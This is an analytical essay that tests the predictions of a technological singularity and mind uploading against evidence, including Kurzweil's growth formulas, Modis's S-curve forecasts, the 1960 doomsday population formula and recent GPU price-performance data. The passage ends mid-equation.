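# Does science support the predictions of a technological singularity and of mind uploading?

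## What do the two predictions claim, and what do they assume?

The technological singularity is a predicted period in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and technical change becomes too fast to foresee. Mind uploading is a predicted technology for copying a particular person's mind from the brain into a computer. The same people often expect both. Transhumanist writers, who favour using technology to overcome human biological limits, and singularitarian writers, who expect a singularity and usually welcome it, tend to treat uploading as one result of a singularity. But the two predictions rest on largely different assumptions, so evidence against one may not weaken the other.

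Each prediction can be made as any of three claims. The weakest is that a singularity or mind uploading is possible in principle, because no law of nature forbids it. A stronger claim is that it is feasible, meaning that people could achieve it with the knowledge and money they can realistically expect to have. The strongest is that it will happen by a given date. Popular accounts and some critics mix up these claims. A missed date shows little about feasibility, but a sound proof of impossibility would refute all three claims.

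### The case for a singularity

The core argument comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that would greatly outdo even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work, roughly what writers now call a superintelligence. Designing machines is intellectual work, so this machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called this runaway improvement an "intelligence explosion". The argument leaves open how large each improvement would be and how long it would take. When later theorists wrote the loop as an equation, the outcome depended on those quantities. Good also thought that the first machine's designers would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both before they could build it.

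In a passage that Vernor Vinge quotes in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Good also wrote that it was more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. Good's argument does not imply that date, and nobody had built one by the end of the century.

Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer, wrote the essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium. It gave the singularity its present name, though Vinge credits the mathematician John von Neumann with an earlier use. In the 1950s, von Neumann spoke of technical progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three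 depend largely on better hardware. Vinge extrapolated mainly from decades of steady hardware improvement when he wrote that he would be surprised to see the event before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge also described how his prediction could fail, which is rare in this literature. Some researchers suspected that a single neuron computes far more than their colleagues assumed. If they were right, the computers of 1992 might have fallen short of a brain by a factor of ten billion. In the early 2000s, engineers would then find chip design too complex to manage, hardware performance would level off, and the singularity would never happen. Vinge also wrote, "If the technological Singularity can happen, it will", because he argued that the economic and military advantages of automation are too great for any ban to hold. That is a reason to think people would choose to build such a machine, but not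 that they could do so by 2030.

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who now works on AI at Google, turned the hardware trend into a general law, which he called the law of accelerating returns in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). According to this law, technologies, above all computing, improve exponentially, at a rate that itself rises, because each advance helps engineers make the next. The book's early chapters cover the law, then the computing capacity of a brain, and then the software of human intelligence, which Kurzweil hoped to obtain by reverse-engineering the brain.

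In his questions and answers on *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil estimated that about ten quadrillion (10<sup>16</sup>) calculations per second would match the function of every region of the brain, and that $1,000 would buy that much computing by 2020. He predicted that neuroscientists would have effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s, and that engineers would have the hardware and software for human-level intelligence by the end of that decade. Machines would then redesign themselves in ever shorter cycles until unenhanced people could no longer follow. He set the date of the singularity at 2045, when one year's new machine intelligence would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. To the objection that nobody can predict inventions, he replied that physicists can predict the behaviour of a gas even though nobody can predict the path of a single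 molecule. The comparison assumes that inventions, like molecules, follow stable statistics, which is the point in dispute.

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept his predicted dates of 2029 for a machine that passes a strict Turing test, by holding a typed conversation that judges cannot tell from a human's, and 2045 for the singularity. But his emphasis has shifted, and he now describes the singularity as the point at which people merge with AI by connecting their brains to artificial neurons in remote data centres, which would expand their intelligence millions of times over.

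### One word for several claims

In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, the philosopher and futurist Anders Sandberg counted nine meanings of "singularity" and found three main groups: accelerating change, a horizon beyond which nobody can predict, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. Many writers, including Kurzweil, combine them. The definition in his 2005 book, reproduced in MIT Libraries' *Year 145* (2011), concerns the pace of change and its impact on human life. The questions and answers emphasize machines that redesign themselves, and his 2024 book emphasizes the merger of humans with AI.

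A singularity in one of these senses could happen without the others. Technology could improve exponentially for a century without any machine redesigning itself. Machines could also overtake people without any acceleration, as in a model from Sandberg's survey. In that model, machine ability rises by the same amount every year, but people barely notice differences among machines far below human level. Little seems to happen for decades. Then machines cross the narrow band of human ability within a few years, and it looks like a sudden leap. So the abrupt arrival of such machines would be weak evidence for a law of acceleration.

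Much of the disagreement is about the shape of the growth curve. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. If computing per dollar doubles every two years, it grows about a thousandfold in twenty years and another thousandfold in the next twenty. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks. If the first doubling takes ten years, the next five, the next two and a half, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years, and the formula reaches infinity on a definite date. Logistic growth, or the S-curve, looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. Knowledge might grow this way if, to use Sandberg's example, nature holds only a finite number of useful facts. The "singularity" would then be the middle of the S, where growth stops accelerating and starts to slow.

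The singularity prediction doesn't depend on infinite progress, so it isn't refuted by some critics' objection that nothing physical becomes infinite. Sandberg found few writers, if any, who think infinite progress plausible, and Kurzweil uses "singularity" as a metaphor for change too great to comprehend. But an exponential curve looks the same at every point, so it doesn't single out a date, and the forecaster has to choose a threshold on other grounds. AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, finds it unclear why the threshold should be a billion times all human intelligence, or why the events Kurzweil expects in the early 2030s would not already be transformation enough. Even if the computing curve had been perfectly accurate so far, the 2045 date would still depend partly on the choice of threshold.

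### What uploading would involve

A neuron, or nerve cell, has branches called dendrites that carry signals towards its cell body and a fibre called the axon that carries signals away. The signal that travels down the axon is a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second. A synapse is a junction where one neuron passes signals to another, usually by releasing a chemical that makes the receiving cell more or less likely to fire a spike. Synapses strengthen and weaken with use, which is why most neuroscientists look for memory there. The connectome is the map of a nervous system's neurons and the synapses between them. A human connectome would contain about a hundred billion neurons and perhaps a quadrillion (10<sup>15</sup>) connections, according to the round figures in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), by Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

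That document, a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop at Oxford, is still the standard technical statement of the idea. The plan is to scan a particular brain's structure in detail and use the scan to build a software model that behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Sandberg and Bostrom called this whole brain emulation rather than simulation, because an emulation reproduces a system's outputs by reproducing their internal causes at some chosen level of detail, while a simulation can match the outputs by any means that work.

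Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a large language model (a program that learns the statistical patterns of text) trained on one person's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent something plausible. An emulation would retrieve the memory from the copied brain structure, or report that none was there. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain, and more training on the same pages would not help.

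Emulating a brain at a "chosen level of detail" requires a large assumption, that the brain's behaviour can be predicted without tracking the details below that level. Computers have this separation of levels, so a program can emulate an old computer by reproducing its stored bits and the operations on them while ignoring the currents in the wires. A turbulent fluid has no such separation. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that the brain has one somewhere between the atom and the whole organ, and accepted that emulation would be infeasible if someone showed that it does not.

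If such a level exists, they argued, people could emulate a brain by knowing its parts, their connections and the local rules for how each part changes, without understanding how the brain produces thought. The emulation plan differs in this from the predictions of Good and Kurzweil, who both expected to understand how the brain works and to build machines from that understanding.

The roadmap also claims less than its popular reputation suggests. Its levels of success run from a complete scan, to a model that shows generic brain activity, to one that reproduces the activity of a particular individual. Sandberg and Bostrom set aside two further levels, an emulation with conscious experience and one that counts as the same person, as too poorly understood to assess. They estimate that full human emulation should be possible before mid-century if a model of the electrical behaviour of cell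 membranes is detailed enough and computers keep improving at the established rate. They also point out that even if a computer can in theory compute whatever a brain computes, it does not follow that anyone can build one able to finish the computation.

### The premises side by side

The table breaks each prediction into the steps it requires and gives the consequence if a step fails.

| Prediction | Premise | If the premise is false |
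|---|---|---|
| Singularity | Past technological progress follows a law | The dates lose their basis, but a singularity may still come |
| Singularity | Computing power continues on that law | Machines reach any given threshold later, or never |
| Singularity | Enough computing power yields intelligence | Faster hardware does not lead to superintelligence |
| Singularity | Intelligence improves itself | Machines may surpass people without any runaway |
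| Uploading | Instruments can scan a brain in enough detail | There is nothing to build the model from |
| Uploading | Researchers can read function from the scan | The result is a static map |
| Uploading | A computer can run the model | Uploading stays possible only in principle |
| Uploading | The running model is a mind | The copy behaves like the person and experiences nothing |
| Uploading | That mind is the same person | The copy is somebody else, with the original's memories |

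Both predictions depend on computers much more powerful than those of 1993 or 2008, and both assume that a machine can do what a brain does. A singularity does not require the machine to be conscious, since an unconscious superintelligence that designed its own successors would satisfy Good's argument. But a person who hoped to survive by uploading would not do so if the upload were unconscious. Uploading also needs substrate independence, the thesis that a mind depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of.

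Uploading does not need acceleration or self-improving machines, since scientists could achieve it after three centuries of slow work. A singularity does not need brain scans either. The language models that Kurzweil cites as signs of progress, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, learned mainly from text. Still, either development might help bring about the other. A superintelligence might solve the problems of scanning, and Sandberg expects that if people could copy minds like software, extremely rapid economic growth would be likely.

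### Who disputes what

The critics mostly attack the premises nearest to their own fields. The physicist Theodore Modis sees S-curves in the history of technology where Kurzweil sees continuing exponentials, and another physicist, Roger Penrose, argues that human understanding goes beyond anything a computer can do. Economists measure research productivity, the technical progress obtained from a given amount of research effort, and ask whether a decline in it would cancel the gains from better tools. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves proposed a "complexity brake", meaning that the brain becomes harder to understand as researchers learn more about it. Many neuroscientists doubt that anyone could read a brain's function from a map of its wiring. Supporters of emulation concede part of this, and Zanichelli and colleagues call the inference from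 structure to function an unsolved challenge. The philosopher John Searle denies that running a program is ever enough to produce a mind. Kurzweil anticipated much of this in the last chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, where he replies to critics who cite the limits of exponential trends, the slow progress of software, the complexity of neurons, quantum effects in the brain and the problem of consciousness.

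The science journalist John Horgan called the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision", in a passage that the philosopher John Messerly quotes in *Is The Singularity A Religious Doctrine?* (2016), and the physicist Richard Jones has likewise described such hopes as wishful thinking. Some of Kurzweil's claims lend support to this charge. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) recounts how he told an audience in 2024 that from 2029 a diligent person would regain a full year of life expectancy for every year that passed, and that some of those present would "absolutely" live to five hundred. Messerly rightly replies that people can want things that turn out to be true. Nobody's fear of death changes what a microscope can resolve or how fast a chip can run. Horgan also argues that each mind may be too irreducible for anyone to extract it from a brain, and this factual argument needs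 an answer whatever the believers' motives. But Messerly claims too much when he sets technological immortality apart from the religious kind because science makes it possible, since something possible may still be impractical or far off. Motive does matter when judging how far to trust a forecaster. Someone who hopes to live to see the event has a reason to favour the data series and the threshold that bring it closer, so readers have a reason to check both.

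## Does technological progress follow a law that can be extrapolated?

Kurzweil's predicted dates depend on the law of accelerating returns, the idea that each advance speeds up the next. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that success also attracts money, which speeds up progress. Any single method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually reaches its limits, but he expected engineers to find a new one each time. He estimated that the overall rate of progress was doubling about every ten years. On that estimate, the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

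### The equations

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil derives the law from two assumptions. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

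V = c<sub>1</sub>W

dW/dt = c<sub>2</sub>V

Here c<sub>1</sub> and c<sub>2</sub> are constants. Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c<sub>1</sub>c<sub>2</sub>W. Anything that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so W = W<sub>0</sub>e<sup>c<sub>1</sub>c<sub>2</sub>t</sup>, where W<sub>0</sub> is the initial knowledge.

In Kurzweil's data, however, the doubling time of computing power fell from three years early in the twentieth century to two in the middle and one by 2005. So he added a term for the resources that people spend on computing, N, which also grow exponentially: N = c<sub>3</sub>e<sup>c<sub>4</sub>t</sup>. Knowledge now grows in proportion to both N and V:

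dW/dt = c<sub>1</sub>c<sub>2</sub>c<sub>3</sub>e<sup>c<sub>4</sub>t</sup>W

The solution, with A a constant, is a double exponential:

W = A exp[(c<sub>1</sub>c<sub>2</sub>c<sub>3</sub>/c<sub>4</sub>)e<sup>c<sub>4</sub>t</sup>]

The growth rate itself now grows exponentially. W soon becomes enormous, but it has a finite value on every date, however distant.

Kurzweil also works out a version that does reach infinity. If dW/dt = W<sup>a</sup>, where the exponent a is greater than 1, growth is hyperbolic. He rejects it because he finds it "hard to imagine infinite knowledge, given apparently finite resources of matter and energy", and because he thinks a double exponential matches the data.

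The mathematics is sound, but the result depends on the exponent a, which Kurzweil assumes rather than measures. W grows exponentially if a is exactly 1, reaches infinity on a definite date if a is above 1, and grows more slowly than exponentially if a is below 1. If a is one half, for example, W eventually grows only as the square of time. Kurzweil calls his choice of 1 conservative, because independent innovations multiply each other's effects, as when a faster circuit runs a better algorithm. But if each discovery makes the next one harder to find, the exponent could be below 1. Nobody has a unit for "world knowledge", so nobody can check the equations directly. Kurzweil could use the prices and speeds of real machines as evidence for computing, but his main evidence for progress as a whole was a chart of milestones.

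### The chart of milestones

The chart, "Countdown to Singularity", plots the great events in the history of life and technology. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. In the best-known version, both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the time by ten. The points fall close to a straight line, with the intervals between events shrinking from billions of years to a few decades.

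One version uses data collected by Modis, who later became one of Kurzweil's most persistent critics. He had combined 302 events from fifteen timelines into 28 clusters, from the Big Bang to the internet. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) acknowledges that only twelve of the timelines were independent. One had arrived without dates, so he supplied them. Another consisted of his own guesses, and one source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted for a class.

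The biologist P. Z. Myers objected to Kurzweil's choice of events. Kurzweil counts the appearance of mammals, primates and humans as innovations, but one could find similar branchings in the ancestry of cows, which was the same as ours for most of the history of life. According to *A Cute Gimmick* (2006), Kurzweil also treats the telephone, electricity and radio as a single event, and if they were separated by about fifteen years each, the points would no longer fit the line. Log-log axes also hide imprecision, since doubling or halving a figure hardly moves its point. The same article describes a chart that someone might have drawn in 1906, with the printing press 450 years back, the steam engine 200, the railway 100, the telegraph 70, the telephone 30 and radio 12. That chart points to a singularity around 1945.

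*Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) gives a short proof of how such a line can arise. A list-maker who wants to cover all of history and still include recent events might space the entries evenly along a logarithmic timeline, at 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 years ago. The event of 100 years ago then has a gap of 90 years after it, and the event of 1,000 years ago a gap of 900. Every gap is the same fraction of the event's age, which gives a straight line like Kurzweil's on log-log axes, whatever happened in history. The axes alone would not produce this line, because events at a steady one per century would give a flat one. The line slopes because older events are sparser on the list, and the chart cannot show whether they were sparser in history. Modis concedes in an afterthought that fading memory would be enough to explain the pattern, just after someone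 told him that Facebook belonged on the list beside the internet.

It isn't obvious that the acceleration has continued even in recent history, where the records are good. *A Cute Gimmick* suggests that major inventions have come at a roughly constant pace since the industrial revolution, every 15 to 20 years. Few people born later have seen more change than someone who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s. That lifetime included the arrival of electric light, cars, aircraft, antibiotics and nuclear power, and an 80 percent fall in child mortality in industrialized countries.

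Kevin Drum, in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), extended the line on Kurzweil's chart from about 1975, where the points stopped, to 2005. According to the extended line, major inventions should by then have been coming about once a week. Drum agreed with Kurzweil that machines would reach human intelligence and objected only to the chart. Kurzweil replied that it isn't valid to extend a log-log plot, because a logarithmic scale of years before the present cannot show the future, and that he meant only to show that change had accelerated in the past. That is a fair defence, but it means the chart can't be used to predict when anything will happen, despite its title.

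Switching to ordinary axes doesn't help. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium, Kevin Kelly points out that an exponential on ordinary axes seems to shoot upwards at the right-hand edge of the chart, wherever that edge is. If you add ten more years, the part that looked steep becomes a gentle slope, and the steep rise appears at the new edge.

### Every exponential as the start of an S-curve

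Kurzweil finds exponentials in many places. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Singularity Is Far*, lists transistor density, economic output, the resolution of brain imaging, the number of mobile phones and the cost of DNA sequencing among the things he plots. Modis accepts that many technologies have grown exponentially for decades, but he argues that each such exponential is the early part of an S-curve. Logistic growth occurs when growth is proportional both to the amount already there and to the share of the ceiling still unfilled:

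dX/dt = αX(1 − X/M)

M is the ceiling and α is the initial growth rate. Biologists use the equation for rabbits in a fenced field. While there are few rabbits, the bracket is close to 1 and the population grows exponentially. As they fill the field, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops.

An exponential and an S-curve that begin on the same path are hard to tell apart at first. When X has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the exponential exceeds the S-curve by a factor of 1/(1 − p). At 1 percent of the ceiling, the gap is about 1 percent, which is invisible in most data. At 13 percent, the factor is 1/0.87, or about 1.15, and Modis thinks most people would agree that a 15 percent gap is unmistakable. The ceiling is then 1/0.13, or about 7.7, times the present level.

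Modis uses this figure against Kurzweil's claim that many technologies are nearing the "knee" of their exponential, where the curve suddenly turns upwards. An exponential has no knee, because it is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and on an ordinary scale the apparent bend moves when you change the height of the chart. Modis therefore reinterprets the knee as the time when a growing technology starts to seriously affect society, and argues from examples that this happens at 7 to 13 percent of the ceiling. For instance, cumulative US oil production was about 7 percent of its eventual total in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all the horses. So at most fourteenfold growth would remain after the knee, which is much too little for a singularity.

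I find no support for that limit in the mathematics. A curve that still looks exponential could be at 10 percent of its ceiling or at a millionth of it.

Modis rules out the small fractions because he thinks a process below a tenth of its final size cannot matter much. Computers are a counterexample, since they had changed banking, science and war long before chips held a tenth of the transistors they hold now.

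Modis makes a stronger argument about how to choose between curves. Kurzweil judged his fits by their correlation with the data, but a high correlation shows only that two things rise together. Any two rising straight lines are perfectly correlated, even if one is nearly flat and the other nearly vertical. Modis prefers chi-squared, which adds up the squared distances between the data and the curve, so a lower score means a closer fit. For US gross domestic product (GDP), the logistic scored 1,112 and the exponential 3,250. Part of the logistic's advantage is automatic, because it has one more adjustable number, the ceiling.

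Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but he argues that a new S-curve begins as the old one flattens, and that the whole chain will reach its limit only after the singularity. Modis answers that the chain saturates too. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves and Italy built its railways in three, and each set of waves traced a larger S-curve. But both series have obvious limits, set by the number of stable elements and the size of Italy. Fitting a curve cannot show whether computing has a limit that close.

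One of Modis's examples has since come to support Kurzweil's view. US oil production fell by about half between 1970 and 2008, roughly as it would if cumulative production followed an S-curve. Hydraulic fracturing then raised production, which passed its 1970 record in 2018.

### How Modis's forecasts turned out

In 2012 Modis expected transistors per processor to increase less than eightfold, over about three more generations of chips, before reaching a ceiling in the late 2020s. The newest processor on his chart, Intel's Poulson, had 3.1 billion transistors. Apple's M3 Max, released in 2023, has 92 billion, about thirty times as many. The comparison is inexact because Apple's chip includes a large graphics processor, but the forecast was clearly too low.

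His forecasts for internet use were no better. He expected it to level off at 72 percent of Americans and not much above 67 percent of people in the European Union, and at 33 percent in the rest of the world within ten years. He predicted that a new wave would start only after a decade of slow growth. Internet use in both the United States and the European Union is now above 90 percent. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated that 5.5 billion people worldwide were online in 2024. Even if that included every American and every EU resident, more than 60 percent of people elsewhere were online.

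The GDP forecast is harder to judge. Modis expected US growth to slow progressively from 2013, around the midpoint of his logistic S-curve. Official figures show no sign of this yet. Growth averaged about 2.5 percent a year from 2013 to 2024, compared with 1.8 percent in the decade before, which included the financial crisis. But a logistic curve bends very gently near its midpoint. An economy growing by 2.5 percent a year at the midpoint would, ten years later, add only about 6 percent less output each year than it did then. Normal booms and recessions easily hide a difference of that size.

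Modis had more success forecasting AIDS deaths. In the late 1980s, when some forecasters feared a catastrophe, he fitted an S-curve to US deaths up to 1988 and predicted that the disease would level off at 2.3 percent of all deaths. The figures followed his curve until the mid-1990s, when better drugs brought deaths down. By 1988 the epidemic was already nearly halfway to that ceiling, so the data he used included the bend in the curve.

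Early data do not determine an S-curve's ceiling. An exponential that matches the curve's early growth exceeds it by a factor of only 1/(1 − p), where p is the fraction of the ceiling reached so far. If the data are uncertain by 7 percent, nobody can distinguish an exponential from an S-curve that is still below about 7 percent of its ceiling, and any ceiling more than about fourteen times the present level fits equally well. An S-curve fitted too early is therefore no better a guide to the future than an exponential. For example, Modis's fit to world population in the twentieth century levels off below about ten billion people, while his fit to the past two thousand years levels off at 1.75 trillion, with an uncertainty of up to 75 percent.

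### AI as a milestone

Modis also fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to his milestones. The exponential predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and then every few days, with infinite change soon afterwards. The logistic predicted the next milestone in 2033 and the one after that in 2078. Modis (2020), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, gave the first three exponential dates as 2008, 2015 and 2018, and concluded that the exponential had failed because no milestone had appeared. He suggested that the 2033 milestone might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

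The result of this test depends on who chooses the milestones. A more generous judge could have filled at least one or two of the gaps by counting smartphones, which began to spread in 2007, or two advances from 2012, the gene-editing method CRISPR and the breakthrough in image recognition that started the present boom in AI. But nobody could find enough milestones to match an exponential that required one every few days by 2022.

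AI also arrived earlier than the logistic predicted. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, added it to the list as a milestone about as important as the internet, and Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, dated it to 2023, ten years before his earlier forecast. In the meantime he had changed the list, which now has fourteen milestones, all from human history, starting with the domestication of fire. He fits them with a bell-shaped curve, the rate of growth of a logistic, and places AI near the top. He expects the next milestone around 2050, perhaps from bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing, and expects it to add less than AI did.

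The dates show no slowdown so far. The last four milestones are at 1903, 1949, 1995 and 2023, so the gaps between them are 46, 46 and 28 years, and the latest gap is the shortest on the list. The evidence that change is about to slow comes from the fitted curve. Modis also uses the time until the next milestone to measure how much a milestone adds, with a shorter wait meaning a larger addition, so nobody can measure how much AI has added until the next milestone arrives.

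### The formula that reached infinity in November 2026

A more famous extrapolation comes from *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), which fitted a formula to two dozen estimates of world population going back to the time of Christ. The formula predicts an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that has just passed.

Population models usually assume that crowding slows growth, as with the rabbits. Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues at the University of Illinois argued that people are different because they communicate and cooperate, so that a larger population is better at overcoming natural limits. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people, N:

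dN/dt = a<sub>0</sub>N<sup>1/k</sup> × N

This is the hyperbolic equation that Kurzweil rejected for knowledge, with an exponent of 1 + 1/k. The best fit had k close to 1, so the exponent was about 2, and the solution was:

N = 1.79 × 10<sup>11</sup> / (2026.87 − t)<sup>0.99</sup>

For 1960, the bracket is 66.87 years. Raising it to the power 0.99 gives about 64.1, and dividing by that gives 2.8 billion people. The table compares the formula's results with rounded UN estimates. The last column shows how fast the population would have to grow to stay on the curve.

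| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% a year |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 2.5% a year |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% a year |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 14% a year |

For more than three decades, the formula seemed to underestimate the world's population. *Papers on World Population* lists Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The population fell below the formula's curve only in the 1990s. When the date came, there were about 8.3 billion people.

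The original fit gave good grounds for confidence by the usual standards, but the date was less certain than it looked. The fit covered nearly two thousand years with a typical error of about 7 percent, and the estimated uncertainty on the date was five and a half years. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. However, *End of the world in 2026?* reports that moving the date to around 2100 and raising k to 1.17 also gives a reasonable fit, although that comparison includes data from after 1960.

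The trend broke because people began to have fewer children. World population growth peaked at a little over 2 percent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen to about 1 percent. In *1960*, Scott Alexander (2019) explains the old trend as a loop in which more people made more discoveries, discoveries produced more food, and more food supported more people. The loop could not have sped up forever, because there is a limit to how fast people can reproduce, but it broke well before that limit, when richer families chose to have fewer children than they could feed. Von Foerster and colleagues had called for smaller families, and their date was conditional on growth continuing as before.

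### Two readings of the hyperbola

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, found the same kind of curve in Kurzweil's milestones. Korotayev plotted the number of milestones per year instead of the gap between them. The best fit was not exponential, as Kurzweil had described it, but hyperbolic:

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

The formula gives about one milestone per thousand years around the year 29 and one per century around 1829. It fits the data with an R<sup>2</sup> of 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit. A separate list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov gave a singularity date of 2027, almost the same as von Foerster's.

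The agreement is less impressive than it looks. A constant of about 2 means that each milestone is roughly twice as far from 2029 as the next one. This even logarithmic spacing results when people include progressively fewer events the further back they go, and any list made this way will point to a singularity near the date it was compiled. Population figures do not have this problem, because nobody selects them for their importance. Korotayev does not expect runaway acceleration. He interprets the singularity date as an inflection point, after which the pace of change will start to slow, as population growth already has.

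Alexander thinks the slowdown could be temporary. He points out that the world economy took less and less time to double for thousands of years, on a trend that pointed to infinite growth in the early twenty-first century. Around 1960, the doubling time stopped shrinking. Income per person had hardly changed for most of that history, so economic growth mostly reflected population growth, and the trend ended when population growth began to slow. Machines such as tractors replaced human labour but could not invent anything, so a richer world no longer got proportionally more researchers.

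AI might restore the missing link, because money could buy more AI systems, which could do more research and so produce more money. Alexander calls this argument very speculative and expects that some other bottleneck would eventually stop the growth. The argument requires that AI systems can do research themselves, and that the number of AI researchers grows at least as fast as discoveries become harder to find. The population record cannot show whether either condition holds, because every researcher in it was human.

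## Has computing power kept to the predicted curve, and how far can it go?

The law of accelerating returns is easier to test on computers than on historical milestones, because processors have known prices and speeds. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil fitted a formula to the calculating machines of the twentieth century. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, then:

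S = 10<sup>E</sup>, where E = 6.00 × (20.40/6.00)<sup>(year − 1900)/100</sup> − 11.00

For 1900, E is 6 − 11 = −5, which gives roughly one calculation a day. For 2000, E is 20.4 − 11 = 9.4, which gives 2.5 billion calculations a second. The formula is a double exponential, so its doubling time shrinks, from four years in 1900 to fourteen months in 2000 and less than eleven months in 2026.

For 2023, E is 6 × 4.505 − 11 = 16.03, so $1,000 should have bought 1.1 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second, about what Kurzweil thinks a human brain performs. This agrees with the appendix's prediction that $1,000 would buy the equivalent of one brain around 2023 and of ten billion brains around 2049. For 2026, the formula gives 1.1 × 10<sup>17</sup>.

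Kurzweil has given other dates too. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he expected $1,000 to buy 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second by 2019. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he expected it to buy twice that by about 2020. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, page 119 of the 2005 book puts 10<sup>17</sup> in the early 2030s, several years later than the date given by the formula in the book's appendix.

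### The formula against real processors

A chip's speed depends on its precision, the number of bits it uses for each number. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the operations a chip can do per second. Scientific programs usually need 32 or 64 bits, but AI programs can work with far fewer. A 4-bit number can take only sixteen values, so counting 4-bit operations as "calculations" is generous to Kurzweil.

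The table uses two graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple operations at once. The RTX 4090 was NVIDIA's fastest consumer card in 2023, and the RTX 5090 is its successor. The speeds are theoretical peaks from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* and HMC-Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs*. The 5090 was supposed to cost $2,000, but Club386's *Average Nvidia GeForce RTX 50 GPU prices rise by up to 39%* (2026) gives a typical price of $4,700 in August 2026, after a shortage of memory chips.

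| Card and price | Precision | Operations per second per $1,000 | Formula exceeds this by |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 in 2023, $1,600 | 32-bit | 5.2 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 210 times |
| RTX 4090 in 2023, $1,600 | 8-bit | 4.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 26 times |
| RTX 5090 in 2026, $2,000 | 32-bit | 5.2 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 2,100 times |
| RTX 5090 in 2026, $2,000 | 8-bit | 4.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 260 times |
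| RTX 5090 in 2026, $2,000 | 4-bit | 8.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 130 times |
| RTX 5090 in 2026, $4,700 | 8-bit | 1.8 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 620 times |

The formula's predictions were wrong for both years, and the error is growing. It predicted a tenfold improvement between 2023 and 2026. The 5090 is 27 percent faster than the 4090 at equal precision, but its launch price was 25 percent higher, so computing per dollar barely improved.

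The formula's prediction is still too high under more favourable assumptions. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* page advertises 3,352 trillion operations per second, a figure that counts 4-bit operations and assumes that the chip can skip half of them because they involve zeros. Even at the card's launch price, the formula predicts 66 times as many. Adjusting for inflation since 2005 would narrow the gap by a factor of less than two. The comparison also leaves out the rest of the computer, so it understates the price of a working machine. At 8-bit precision and the launch price, the 5090 provides what the formula predicted for 2018, so computing is about eight years behind.

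Kurzweil's later figures show a similar miss. In 2024 he wrote that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, after inflation, and that price-performance was doubling about every sixteen months. The formula implies a factor of about 220,000 between 2005 and 2023. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) finds that his data fall two orders of magnitude short of his forecast for 2023. Kurzweil nevertheless wrote that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity."

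An 11,200-fold improvement supports Kurzweil's general claim that computing keeps getting exponentially cheaper. But his law requires double exponential growth, in which the doubling time itself keeps falling. He put the doubling time at one year in 2005, and by his own account it later rose, so the growth is no longer double exponential.

### What kept computers improving

For about thirty years, smaller transistors made chips faster without making them hotter. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. A switching circuit uses power

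P = CV<sup>2</sup>f

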